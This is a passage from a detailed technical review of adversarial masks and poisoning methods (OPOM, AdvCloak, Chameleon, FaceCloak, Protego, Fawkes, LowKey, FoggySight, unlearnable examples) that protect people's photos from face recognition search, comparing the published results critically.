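In the second row of the table, the convex hull update is meant to move the embedding in the direction (0.8, −0.6), directly away from the clean holiday photo. The affine hull would give the direction (1, 0), and the class centre about (0.55, −0.83). Changing the mask can rarely move the embedding in exactly the intended direction, because the same mask also has to move the newspaper picture's embedding.

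### How well OPOM works

Zhong and Deng tested OPOM on 500 ordinary people and 500 celebrities. They made each person's mask from at most 10 photos and tested it on other photos of that person, 5 for each ordinary person and 10 for each celebrity. In each test, they used a masked photo to search a database that held one clean photo of the same person and photos of strangers, about 10,000 in the tests on ordinary people and 13,233 in the tests on celebrities. They paired each masked photo with every other test photo of the same person in turn, which gave 10,000 tests for ordinary people and 45,000 for celebrities.

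The surrogates were ResNet-50 models trained on CASIA-WebFace with one of three losses: ArcFace, CosFace or softmax, the standard loss for classifiers. The six target models differed from the surrogates in loss or design. The table shows top-1 protection with the softmax surrogate. The last two rows are universal masks, one made from the photos of all 500 people set aside for mask-making and the other by GAP, a network trained to generate universal noise.

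| Mask | Ordinary people, range across targets | Ordinary people, average | Celebrities, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPOM, convex hull | 58.7–82.9% | 74.2% | 59.8% |
| OPOM, class centre | 57.1–82.1% | 73.1% | 58.4% |
| OPOM, affine hull | 52.7–77.8% | 68.8% | 54.3% |
| Away from own clean version | 52.4–77.4% | 68.3% | 52.3% |
| One mask for everybody | 24.2–54.0% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| GAP, for everybody | 13.1–33.6% | 25.3% | 37.7% |

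Making the mask for one person matters much more than the choice of hull. For ordinary people, the convex hull scores only about 6 percentage points higher than the simplest person-specific mask, and one point higher than the class centre. Adding momentum and dropout to improve transfer removes most of the gain over the simplest mask. The convex hull then averages 77.5% and the simplest mask 76.5%.

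Zhong and Deng also tried moving each masked photo away from all the user's clean photos, with equal weight on each. The results were within 0.1 percentage points of the class centre's on every target in the table. The two methods are in fact identical for squared distances, because any point z satisfies

Σⱼ ‖z − f(xⱼ)‖² = n ‖z − μ‖² + constant.

OPOM uses ordinary distances, so for OPOM the match is only approximate.

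Protection is much lower for celebrities, except with the universal masks. This is likely because celebrity photos vary more in make-up, lighting and pose, so ten of them are less representative of the person's other photos. With the ArcFace surrogate, the universal mask protected celebrities against MobileNet slightly better than OPOM did, at 58.8% to 57.5%.

The top-5 results are also lower. For ordinary people, the convex hull's average falls from 74.2% to 65.0%, so in about a third of tests the user's clean photo is still among the five nearest.

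Zhong and Deng found that masks tend to fail when a new photo differs clearly from the ones used to make the mask, for instance because of a large turn of the head, different lighting or something covering part of the face. They also made masks from web photos of Benedict Cumberbatch and Martin Freeman and added them to video frames from the series *Sherlock*. The masked faces became less similar to clean web photos of the actors as more photos were used to make the mask, and 15 photos gave good protection. However, they measured average similarity and didn't search for the actors in a database.

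### AdvCloak: a network that produces the mask

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCloak*, replace OPOM's search with a generator, a neural network that takes a photo and outputs noise. The user downloads the generator, runs it on about ten photos and averages the results:

δ = (1/n) Σᵢ G(xᵢ).

If the generator outputs +6, +4 and −1 at one pixel value for three photos, the mask changes that value by their average, +3. The user doesn't have to upload photos to a server or compute gradients.

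Liu and colleagues trained their generator in two stages because an ordinary generator would fit its noise too closely to each photo for an average across a person's photos to be useful. The generator first learned from 50,000 photos to produce a separate mask for each. It then trained on 16 photos of each of 3,000 people. The training program averaged the generator's outputs for each person, added this average to all 16 photos and adjusted the generator to move the masked photos' embeddings away from those of the person's clean photos. AdvCloak can use the same class centre and hulls as OPOM for this step.

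A second network, the discriminator, learned alongside the generator to tell masked photos from clean ones. The generator had to fool both the discriminator and the face model, so training favoured noise that blends in with the face. A further penalty limited the total amount of noise.

Liu and colleagues reran OPOM for comparison and scaled every mask to the same total length of 1,200. With the ArcFace surrogate and the convex hull used for both methods, AdvCloak averaged 79.8% top-1 protection for ordinary people, compared with 71.3% for OPOM. Almost all of this lead comes from targets with a different network design, as the table shows.

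| Target | OPOM | AdvCloak |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| CosFace | 71.3% | 75.9% |
| SFace | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| MobileNet | 64.4% | 83.7% |
| SENet | 74.3% | 79.8% |
| Inception-ResNet | 56.8% | 79.0% |

The OPOM paper reports a higher average, 76.5%, with the ArcFace surrogate. The rerun's shorter mask probably explains part of the difference. On a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, a mask that changed every value by 8 would have a length of about 1,550, while a length of 1,200 corresponds to a typical change of about 6.2. Zhong and Deng raised the average further, to 83.5%, by adding momentum and dropout, which the rerun left out.

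Liu and colleagues also estimated how much protection a user gives up by reusing a mask. Three methods that make a new mask for each photo averaged 88% to 90% against the same six targets. That is about 8 to 10 percentage points more than AdvCloak and 17 to 18 more than OPOM.

### Chameleon: a mask that can be taken off

Some users may want to hide from face search services but still let their own photo app sort their pictures by person. Chow, Hu and colleagues designed Chameleon for this purpose (*Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, 2024). Its reusable noise, the P3-Mask, also serves as a key. The user subtracts the mask from a photo before posting it, and a trusted service adds it back before running face recognition.

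If a pixel value is 120 and the mask value is 9, the posted photo has 111, and adding 9 restores 120. A very dark pixel may not recover exactly. With the same mask value, a pixel of 5 would become −4, which the software raises to 0, so adding 9 gives 9 instead of 5. This error is too rare or too small to matter much in the published test. For the actor Morena Baccarin, average recognition accuracy across eight models was 6.8% with the mask and 100% after its removal. Adding back somebody else's mask lowered accuracy further, to 1.1%, because it put a second layer of noise on the photo. Anyone who obtains the correct mask can also remove it.

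Chameleon learns the mask from small batches of the user's photos, moving each masked photo away from its own clean version without using a hull. Chow and colleagues focus on choosing the surrogates. They look for a team of models that fail on different photos, a property called focal diversity. Measuring it takes only a list of each model's mistakes, so they don't have to compute a mask for every possible team. Of the 28 possible pairs from eight models, the pair with the highest focal diversity gave the best protection.

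The choice of model pair makes a large difference. Masks made with the most diverse pair, an EfficientNet and a ResNet-50 trained on different photo collections, protected 90.7% to 97.4% of photos against the six remaining models. Masks made with the least diverse pair, two ResNets trained on the same collection, protected only 11.4% against the EfficientNet and 55.3% against a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2.

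Chameleon's figures are not comparable with OPOM's. Chow and colleagues masked the reference photos and used clean queries, the reverse of OPOM's test. They also learned each mask from 78 to 113 photos of the person and allowed changes of about 16 levels out of 255, twice OPOM's limit. Their main test covered only ten celebrities and 123 queries, but it did check photos that had not been used to learn the mask. The database held 22 to 32 of these photos for each celebrity, and the person was identified if any one of them was the nearest match.

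Chow and colleagues also ran OPOM with the same noise budget as Chameleon and found OPOM's protection consistently weaker. They report that processing steps such as resizing can lower it by 33%. Chameleon includes these steps when it computes the mask.

### FaceCloak: eight synthetic photos from one real one

OPOM and AdvCloak used up to ten photos of each person, and Chameleon used far more. FaceCloak, published in May 2026 by Yahn and colleagues, needs only one. It computes the photo's ArcFace embedding and passes it to Arc2Face, an image generator that produces new pictures of the same person with different poses, expressions, lighting and clothes. FaceCloak then makes the mask from eight of these pictures.

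The loss uses two other photos as anchors. G⁻ is the face farthest from the user in a collection of photos, and G⁺ is the nearest. If s₁ to s₈ are the synthetic photos, FaceCloak minimises

(1/8) Σᵢ ( ‖f(sᵢ + δ) − f(G⁻)‖ − ‖f(sᵢ + δ) − f(G⁺)‖ ).

The mask therefore moves the user towards the most dissimilar person and away from the most similar one. Suppose a masked synthetic photo is 1.3 from the far anchor and 0.6 from the near one, so it contributes 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7 to the sum. If a better mask changes these distances to 0.8 and 1.1, the contribution falls to −0.3.

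Besides using the larger noise budgets described earlier, FaceCloak learns an attention map along with the mask. The map is a set of weights that multiply the noise at each pixel. One of the larger budgets applies to finely textured areas, which FaceCloak finds in the user's original photo. Because the mask is fixed, the extra noise may show up on smooth skin if the hair falls differently in the next photo.

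Yahn and colleagues used their own code to compare masks made from real and synthetic photos. Masks made from eight synthetic photos worked as well on other models as masks made from eight real ones, and real photos were slightly better only on the surrogate model. Increasing the number of synthetic photos from two to eight raised average protection from 68.8% to 75.0%, while further photos added at most 1.6 percentage points. These tests are good evidence that a user can replace real photos with synthetic ones. They don't depend on results from other papers, unlike FaceCloak's claim to protect better than OPOM and AdvCloak.

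### Does FaceCloak beat the older masks?

For ordinary people, FaceCloak's average top-1 protection is 85.4% with the ArcFace surrogate, 86.7% with CosFace and 88.3% with softmax. Yahn and colleagues report that it beats the next best method by 5.6 to 9.9 percentage points, but they copied the competing results from earlier papers, and the figures aren't directly comparable.

The OPOM figures listed under the ArcFace surrogate are identical to those Zhong and Deng printed for softmax. The correct ArcFace figures average 76.5% instead of 74.2%, and OPOM's figure against SFace is 82.7%, higher than FaceCloak's 80.5%. For the other two surrogates, the OPOM figures match those from Liu and colleagues' rerun, in which OPOM's averages were about 7 points lower than in the OPOM paper.

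FaceCloak's largest gains are against a target labelled IR50, where it reaches 97% to 98%, but that column may compare results against two different models. The older methods' figures come from tests against Inception-ResNet, whereas IR50 usually means a 50-layer ResNet variant for face recognition. Yahn and colleagues call IR50 "Inception Resnet-50", which could mean either network.

The next table omits this column and averages top-1 protection for ordinary people over the other five targets. It uses figures from the OPOM paper and includes OPOM with momentum and dropout, which Yahn and colleagues left out of their comparison.

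| Method | ArcFace surrogate | CosFace surrogate | Softmax surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPOM, convex hull | 79.2% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| OPOM with momentum and dropout | 85.7% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| AdvCloak, class centre | 80.0% | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| FaceCloak | 83.2% | 84.5% | 86.3% |

FaceCloak still leads with two of the three surrogates, but OPOM with momentum and dropout does better with ArcFace and comes close with CosFace.

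FaceCloak also uses more noise. OPOM changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, while FaceCloak allows 32 in some areas. In tests by Yahn and colleagues, FaceCloak without the higher noise limits and the attention map protected 76.6% of photos of ordinary people across all six targets. Raising the limit around the eyes, nose and mouth increased this to 85.8%, and everything else added one more point. Most of FaceCloak's lead for ordinary people could therefore come from stronger noise on the most important parts of the face.

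The anchors may give FaceCloak another advantage. Yahn and colleagues use the same symbol for the collection that supplies the anchors and for the operator's database. If the two were the same in the experiments, each mask moved the user towards a face that was definitely in the database. A real user wouldn't know which faces the operator holds, though a database of billions would probably contain somebody similar.

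FaceCloak's tests are harder than OPOM's in one respect, because they put all the user's other test photos in the database together, while OPOM's include only one at a time.

The results for celebrities are harder to interpret. Yahn and colleagues report that FaceCloak averages about 81% with each surrogate, 13 to 16 points above the next best method. But in their test of the separate parts, the full version reached 87.5% for celebrities, and the version without the extra noise reached 81.0%. The main celebrity results therefore seem to come from the weaker version, which would make the noise budgets comparable. Without the IR50 column, FaceCloak averages 80.0% with the ArcFace surrogate, compared with 70.2% for OPOM with momentum and dropout. However, the photos differ because Yahn and colleagues took celebrities from MS-Celeb-1M, a common training collection, while Zhong and Deng avoided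 people in it.

Rerunning all the methods on the same photos and models would settle most of these questions. The code repository, git-disl's *FaceCloak*, links to the test photos and trained models, so other researchers could do this.

### Bending the mask to fit the pose

FaceCloak can use synthetic photos of a turned head, but the mask it produces is still a flat pattern. When the user looks to the side, the part meant for the left corner of the mouth may end up on the cheek. In video, the mask can look like a faint second face that doesn't move with the real one.

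*Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) stores the noise on a flattened map of the face's surface, much as a world map flattens the globe. Each position on the map corresponds to a part of the face, such as the tip of the nose. For each new photo, a neural network estimates the head's pose and expression and works out which map position is visible at each pixel. Protego then copies the noise from that position to the pixel. Noise for the corner of the mouth therefore stays there when the user turns or smiles, and noise for hidden parts of the face isn't used.

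Protego learns the map by running this process on photos of the user and backpropagating through the copying step. Its loss moves each masked photo away from its clean version and spreads the masked photos apart so that they don't match one another. For two masked photos whose unit-length embeddings have cosine similarity c, the spreading term is −log(1 − c²). This term is zero when the embeddings are at right angles and grows without limit as they become identical.

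Wang and colleagues tested Protego on 20 celebrities in each of two photo collections. For each query photo, they retrieved as many results as the database had photos of that person, and measured recall, the share of those results that showed the person. On FaceScrub, recall fell from 71.7% without masks to at most 1.1% when only the queries or only the reference photos carried masks. On LFW, it fell from 70.1% to at most 2.2%. Recall can make protection look better than checking only the top result would. The database held 92 photos of the actor Bradley Cooper, so a recall of 1.1% for him would mean that about one of the 92 results was correct, and that result could be at the top.

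Older flat masks also did well in the same test, so these low figures don't show that following the pose adds much protection. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the 3D design only when both queries and references carried masks. Recall on FaceScrub was 20.5% with a flat mask and 18.1% with the 3D one. Removing the spreading term had a far larger effect, raising recall to 78.5%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from the 3D design mainly to extreme poses. An average over all photos could hide a larger benefit for turned heads, where OPOM tends to fail. Protego's clearer advantage is in appearance, because its noise stays attached to the face as it moves.

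## How poisoning schemes protect later photos

The user can't add an upload mask to a photo from a street camera or a stranger's phone, because someone else takes the photo and submits it to the search. Poisoning schemes are meant to protect the user in such photos, and rely on noise that the user added to earlier ones.

### Two ways to poison

Reference poisoning leaves the operator's model unchanged but gives it misleading photos to compare new ones with. Suppose a user posts two masked profile pictures, which the operator stores with the embeddings (1.1, −0.2) and (1.2, −0.8). A street camera later takes a clean photo of the user, whose embedding is (0.3, 0.4). This embedding is 1.0 and 1.5 away from the user's two references but only 0.5 away from a neighbour's photo at (0.6, 0.8), so the system misidentifies the user as the neighbour. Without its mask, the first profile picture would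 have been at (0.5, 0.7), only 0.36 away, and the system would have identified the user correctly.

Poisoning the training data changes what the model learns. Suppose an operator trains a classifier on many named photos, and only the user's photos contain a certain faint pattern. The pattern is an easier clue than the face, so the classifier might learn to score the user as 3n + 0.2s, where n is the strength of the pattern and s is the resemblance to the user's face. A masked photo with n = 1 and s = 1 scores 3.2. A later street camera image of the user lacks the pattern, so with n = 0 and s = 1 it scores only 0.2. If a neighbour's score for that image is 0.5, the classifier names the neighbour.

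Some operators fall between the two cases because they keep an existing embedding model and train only a final layer that matches embeddings to names. Misleading embeddings then also distort what this layer learns.

### Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, mainly consider operators of this intermediate kind. Their method ideally looks for the noise δ that moves a photo x as far as possible from its clean embedding, by maximising

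‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

within a noise budget. In practice, Fawkes moves the photo towards a photo t of a very different person, which makes the search faster and avoids extreme embeddings that the operator could easily spot. It minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖ + λ · max(DSSIM(x, x + δ) − ρ, 0).

The second term is zero while the visible change, measured by DSSIM, stays within the budget ρ. Shan and colleagues set ρ at 0.007, which is far stricter than the 0.2 that Ulixes allows. A mask with a DSSIM of 0.010 would therefore add a penalty of 0.003λ. Fawkes runs 1,000 rounds of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each value separately.

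To choose the target person, Fawkes takes a random set of candidates from a public photo collection and computes the average embedding of each. It measures the distance from each average to the nearest of the user's photos and picks the candidate with the largest distance. For example, if one candidate is 1.5 and 1.6 away from the user's two photos and another is 1.7 and 1.3 away, Fawkes picks the first, because 1.5 is larger than 1.3.

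The target person doesn't have to be in the operator's database. The masks link the user's name to a distant part of the embedding space, but a later clean photo still lands in the user's original part. If another person's photos are closer to the clean photo than the masked ones are, the system identifies the user as that person. This requires enough other people in the database. In a test with a collection of public figures, protection rose from 68% when the classifier covered two people to more than 99% when it covered more than six.

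Shifting all of a user's photos towards the same person was a weakness in the Ulixes tests, because the masked photos still matched one another. This matters less for Fawkes, which is designed to separate masked photos from clean ones. However, a new masked photo that the user posts without a name may match the older masked photos in the database.

Shan and colleagues trained four embedding models, one for each pairing of two network designs with two photo collections. When the user and the operator had the same model, protection was 100%. With different models, the masks moved the embeddings much less. To improve transfer, they gave the user's model, the surrogate, ten more rounds of adversarial training. Masks from these surrogates protected 95% to 100% of clean test photos across every combination of surrogate, target and photo collection. Protection was also 100% when the operator trained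 a model from scratch on a collection that included the masked photos.

For the commercial tests, Shan and colleagues used 82 photos of a co-author. They uploaded 50 as named references, with or without masks, and asked each service to identify the other 32, which were unmasked. The table gives the protection rates.

| Service | No mask | Mask from ordinary surrogate | Mask from adversarially trained surrogate |
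|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Fawkes worked against Face++ only with the surrogate's extra training. Azure has a separate training step for uploaded photos, whereas Rekognition compares photos by similarity. Shan and colleagues say Fawkes was not designed to defeat similarity matching, but they still expected it to work because masked and clean photos should have low similarity scores.

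Fawkes also protected users well when the operator processed the photos before training. Blurring them lowered the model's accuracy for other people by up to 18% but left protection above 98%. JPEG compression reduced protection, though it reduced accuracy for other people more. Protection was weakest, at 64%, when the operator's model had much more adversarial training than the user's surrogate. The user then needed a perturbation with a DSSIM above 0.01 to restore protection to 100%.

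### LowKey

LowKey, by Cherepanova and colleagues, has no target person. It moves each photo away from its own clean version in four models at once. In simplified form, it maximises

(1/8) Σᵢ ( ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ) − α · LPIPS(x, x′),

where x is the clean photo, x′ the masked one and f₁ to f₄ the surrogates. A finds the face, aligns it and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels, and G blurs the photo slightly. The factor 1/8 averages over two distances in each of the four models. The last term is the visibility penalty, with α set to 0.05.

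The blurred copy steers the search towards coarse noise. Suppose a mask with fine noise has an average squared distance of 1.8 before blurring and 0.2 after, while a coarser mask has 1.4 and 1.2. The fine mask would win on the unblurred distance alone, but LowKey averages the two distances, which gives 1.0 for the fine mask and 1.3 for the coarser one. The coarser mask therefore wins if both are equally visible. The blur also solves the starting problem described earlier, where a photo compared with itself has no gradient. The blurred copy already differs from the clean photo in the first round, so the search has a gradient to follow.

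LowKey takes 50 steps, each in the direction of the gradient's sign. Cherepanova and colleagues apply the visibility penalty to the whole photo rather than the face crop, which prevents a visible box around the face.

### Is LowKey evasion or poisoning?

Cherepanova and colleagues call LowKey an evasion tool and Fawkes the "data poisoning alternative". The evasion label fits because LowKey computes its noise with an ordinary attack on already trained models. LowKey also works if the operator never trains on the user's photos.

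*Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes evasion from poisoning by which photos the user alters. In evasion, the user alters the photo that the system has to identify. With Fawkes and LowKey, the user alters the photos that the operator collects earlier, and leaves the photo to be identified clean. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore classify both as "training-only clean-label" poisoning, where "clean-label" means that each altered photo is still labelled with the right person's name. "Training" fits less well, because the operator in their main experiments uses a fixed embedding model and a nearest-neighbour search.

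The 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a third grouping. It places Fawkes and LowKey among privacy filters that people apply when sharing photos, and puts methods that make photos useless for training in a separate category.

Masking the references takes much the same noise as masking later photos, since the distance between two photos is the same whichever one carries the mask. But to poison the references, the user has to mask them before the operator collects them. LowKey works this way, while Fawkes can poison either the references or a classifier trained on them.

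### LowKey on commercial services

Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photos, to which they added a million photos of other people. They chose 100 of the 530 celebrities at random and masked all of those celebrities' reference photos. They used a tenth of each celebrity's photos, unmasked, as queries. For the Azure test, they left out the million extra photos because that service trains on named people. The table shows how often the services recognised the protected celebrities, so lower is better for the user.

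| Service and scoring | Clean references | Fawkes references | LowKey references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, top-1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, top-50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, top-1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Even at its strongest setting, Fawkes barely changed the top-50 result, while LowKey prevented nearly every match. Part of LowKey's strength comes from visible noise. With a higher visibility penalty of 0.08, which makes the noise less visible, Rekognition's top-50 accuracy rose from 2.4% to 17.2% and Azure's top-1 accuracy rose from 0.1% to 5.5%.

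Saving the masked photos as JPEG files had little effect. Top-50 accuracy on Rekognition rose to 3.8%, and top-1 accuracy on Azure rose to 0.2%.

Cherepanova and colleagues also tested their own eight face models on blurred photos, since an operator might blur photos to remove noise. Top-1 accuracy on clean photos was 84% to 90% with blurring, compared with about 96% without it. On blurred photos, accuracy was 13% to 23% for masks made without the blur term in the formula and at most 1% for LowKey masks, which are made with it. Blurring therefore recovers some accuracy against the fine noise of masks made without the term, but almost none against LowKey.

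Large photos are harder to protect. If a face is 1,120 pixels wide and the service shrinks it to 112, each remaining pixel combines about 100 original ones, and the user doesn't know exactly how the service combines them. Cherepanova and colleagues masked full-size photos of ten people, who had an average of 17 reference photos each, and tested 20 unmasked photos of each person as queries. Using more steps to compute the noise makes it stronger and more visible.

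| Steps | Rekognition, top-1 | Rekognition, top-50 | Azure, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
| 20 | 34.0% | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| 30 | 20.5% | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| 40 | 14.5% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

With the strongest mask, Rekognition still listed the person among its 50 best matches in about a third of searches. Small query photos, like those from a low-resolution security camera, lowered this rate to 19%. Using only five references per person instead lowered it to 11%, because each extra reference gives the service another chance of a match. For this reason, Cherepanova and colleagues suggest changing profile pictures less often.

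### Why the results for Fawkes conflict

Shan and colleagues report that Fawkes gave 100% protection on Rekognition. Cherepanova and colleagues tested Fawkes and measured protection rates of 22.5% for top-1 and 5.1% for top-50, the latter barely above the 4.6% baseline.

Scoring explains part of the gap. If a masked reference ranks second, top-1 scoring counts it as protected, but top-50 scoring counts it as a match. On the eight models that Cherepanova and colleagues trained, Fawkes lowered top-1 accuracy from about 96% to between 71% and 78%, but top-50 accuracy stayed at almost 97%. The masks evidently moved the references slightly, but rarely far enough for 50 photos of strangers to rank ahead of them.

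The databases also differ in size. Cherepanova and colleagues criticise the original commercial tests for using only 50 reference photos, all of the same person. If the services held no other photos, they could not name anyone else, and a mask succeeded whenever it pushed the similarity below the threshold for a match. Falling below that threshold isn't enough in a ranked search of a million photos, but the additional strangers should push the user further down the list. Database size alone therefore doesn't explain why Fawkes did worse in the larger test.

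The protection also depends on the type of model. Most of the original experiments trained a classifier, which uses all of a person's photos to learn one region of the embedding space for that person's name. If nine of a user's ten masks work well and one barely moves its photo, the classifier may still place the user's region far from the clean photos, while a nearest-neighbour search can find the user from the one weakly masked photo. Cherepanova and colleagues argue that commercial systems mostly use large pretrained embedding models, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that the classifier is less typical of large-scale face recognition.

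None of this fully explains the results on Azure, which does train on uploaded photos. Azure recognised 74.2% of queries in one test and none in the other, though both tests used top-1 scoring there. The original test covered one person and 32 queries, so it doesn't measure how much protection varies between people. The surrogate may be another reason, since even in the original test Fawkes protected only 34% of queries on Rekognition when its surrogate had no adversarial training. The comparison with LowKey appeared in January 2021, three months before a major Fawkes update that changed the surrogate.

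The two teams also disagree about visibility. Shan and colleagues describe the noise as barely detectable at their budget, whereas Cherepanova and colleagues found conspicuous marks at the strongest setting, such as lines on the nose and what looked like moustaches.

### Decoy photos from other people

Fawkes and LowKey can't alter clean photos that the operator already has, such as the portrait and the newspaper picture in the holiday photo example. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposes surrounding such photos with decoys. Other people, called protectors, add noise to photos of themselves so that the embeddings are close to those of the user's clean photos. A search for the user then returns many other names.

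If v is a point near the user's clean embeddings, each protector looks for noise that minimises

D(f(x + δ), v),

where x is a photo of the protector and D is the squared distance after scaling both embeddings to length one. A limit on each pixel value keeps the photo recognisable. If the protectors don't know the operator's model, they use several surrogates and randomly crop, brighten and add noise to the photo during the search.

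Evtimov and colleagues compared several choices of v. The simplest, one clean photo of the user that every protector shares, was the least effective. Even with strong noise, the nearest match showed the user in 80% to 90% of searches. When each protector aimed at a randomly chosen clean photo, that rate fell to about 20%.

The protectors can also aim the decoys at the average of the user's clean embeddings. In the two-number example, the portrait is at (0.5, 0.7) and the newspaper picture at (0.2, 0.9), so the average is (0.35, 0.8). A street camera image at (0.3, 0.4) is 0.36 from the portrait, 0.40 from the decoys and 0.51 from the newspaper picture. The decoys push the newspaper picture down the list, but the portrait stays first. This matches the experiments, in which aiming at the average worked well for long lists of results but less well for the first few, and needed the fewest decoys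 to reduce the user's share of a 50-photo list.

Evtimov and colleagues estimate that a user needs two to four times as many decoys as clean photos if the decoys are made with access to the operator's model. This gives only partial protection, because they also say it takes at least five times as many decoys as clean photos before the nearest match shows the user in less than half of searches. Azure was much harder to mislead. Getting its recognition rate below 10% took 36 decoys for every clean photo and a noise limit of 0.5 instead of 0.04.

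Fawkes includes a similar method that a user can apply alone. The user runs a second account under another name and adds noise to its photos so that the model rates them as similar to the user's clean photos. FoggySight spreads this work over many people, so no one needs a fake account, but the participants have to coordinate. If one protector supplies most of the decoys for a user, a search for the user may consistently return that protector's name, and the protector could suffer the consequences.

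The experiments cover only 19 people with 50 clean photos each. Evtimov and colleagues recommend FoggySight for creating doubt about who is in a photo but say it isn't enough for people who must avoid discovery. Long lists of results usually still included at least one photo of the user.

### Unlearnable examples

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, aim at the training of the model itself. Their noise makes each photo so easy to classify that the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. They look for noise δ and model weights θ that both reduce the training loss:

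min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where y is the correct name and no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. The method alternates between training the surrogate for a few steps and adjusting the noise with PGD, here subtracting the signed gradient to lower the loss. It stops once the surrogate makes few errors on the masked photos.

With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the correct name's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that name. If the noise raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from −0.5 to −0.01, so the photo's training signal for that score is 50 times weaker. A model trained on such photos relies on the noise and performs badly on clean photos.

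For the face test, Huang and colleagues masked the photos of 50 people in a training set that also contained 10,525 unprotected people. They computed the noise using a separate set of 100 celebrities. The trained classifier recognised 16% of clean test photos of the protected people, compared with 86% for everyone else.

But the same model could still verify fairly well whether two clean photos showed the same protected person. It had learned from the unprotected people how faces differ, and this also worked on faces it had not learned to name. Huang and colleagues note that about 2,600 people are enough to train a good embedding model. Verification failed only when they masked the entire training set. The model then ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 53% of the time, close to the 50% from guessing. A few users therefore can't stop a face search service from learning to compare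 faces, even if its classifier can't learn their names.

### Adversarial poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that ordinary adversarial noise works even better for this purpose. They take a model already trained on clean photos and keep its weights θ* fixed. For a photo x with the name y, their noise minimises

L(f_θ*(x + δ), g(y)),

where g assigns every name a different, wrong one. All photos of Alice might receive faint features of Ben, for example, while still carrying Alice's name. A new model trained on them learns to associate Ben's features with Alice. It may then name clean photos of Ben as Alice, and it has learned little that would help it to recognise a clean photo of Alice.

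Fowl and colleagues checked this explanation on CIFAR-10. A network trained on photos with untargeted noise and the correct labels classified only 6.25% of clean test photos correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing. When they relabeled each noisy photo with the class the original model predicted for it, accuracy rose to 75.69%. The noise therefore contained useful features of the wrong class, which agrees with the earlier experiments on non-robust features.

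Huang and colleagues had concluded that noise computed separately for each photo to raise the loss couldn't prevent training. Fowl and colleagues succeeded with this kind of noise, perhaps because they used 250 rounds of PGD instead of 20 and randomly altered the photos during the search.

In the face test, Fowl and colleagues followed the earlier setup, masking only the protected people's photos with the same noise budget of 8/255. Accuracy on those people's clean photos was 8%, compared with 16% for unlearnable examples. However, they generated the noise with a model already trained on WebFace, the collection used in the test, an advantage that a user may not have. The test also measured whether a classifier could identify people, not whether an embedding model could match their photos.

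### Findings since 2025

Most experiments with these methods train a model from random starting weights, but developers often start from a pretrained model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting from a pretrained model removes much of the protection. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 photos after training on masked photos. The pretrained version had first learned from ImageNet. TUE is a version of unlearnable examples designed to transfer between datasets.

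| Noise in training photos | Random starting weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% |

Without noise, the pretrained model reached 84.1% accuracy. It already detects many visible features, so it can connect them to the labels without using the noise. Computing unlearnable examples on a pretrained surrogate barely helped, and accuracy was still 59.8%.

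BAIT, Li and colleagues' method, makes the noise strong enough to override what the photo shows. Each class has its own noise. The surrogate first trains on cat photos with the cat noise and the label "cat". BAIT then adjusts the ship noise until the surrogate labels a cat photo containing it as a ship. A model trained on the masked photos therefore relies more on the noise than on the animal. Li and colleagues didn't test faces, but a model pretrained on faces would probably resist ordinary unlearnable examples at least as well, since it has already learned the features needed to recognize faces. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also treats training from pretrained weights, with some layers kept fixed, as the realistic case.

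Face recognition adds the problem of cropping and resizing. Oh, Park and Lee (2026), in *Unlearnable Faces*, pasted faces of different sizes into larger scenes and trained a classifier on the cropped and resized faces of 25 people. The classifier recognised 72.8% of clean test photos after training on clean faces and 37.0% after training on faces with ordinary unlearnable noise, even though all the noise was on the face. After training on faces protected with their own method, LPID, the classifier recognised 6.8%, close to the 4% expected from guessing.

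LPID accounts for the crop and the resizing when it computes the noise, much as the best upload masks do. Only noise that survives these steps reaches the surrogate, so using the noise budget on fine detail doesn't help the search. With LPID, 93% of the noise's energy was coarse enough to survive resizing, compared with 33% when the noise was computed without these steps. In another test with 50 people, noise spread over the whole photo left accuracy at 70.3%. Confining the noise to the face lowered accuracy to 25.4%, and computing the noise through the crop and resizing lowered accuracy to 2.3%.

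Newer noise may also do more harm to a model when the operator has some clean photos. Huang and colleagues found that masked photos contributed little to training, so the model performed about as well as one trained on only the clean photos. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an image classification test in which a model trained on a clean half of the data reached 91.16% accuracy, but adding the other half in unlearnable form lowered this to 69.68%.

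Oh and colleagues assume that the operator trains a recogniser from scratch. Li and colleagues tested pretrained models, but only ones that classify objects. Neither group tested a face search service that crops each photo and uses an existing embedding model to compare it with others.

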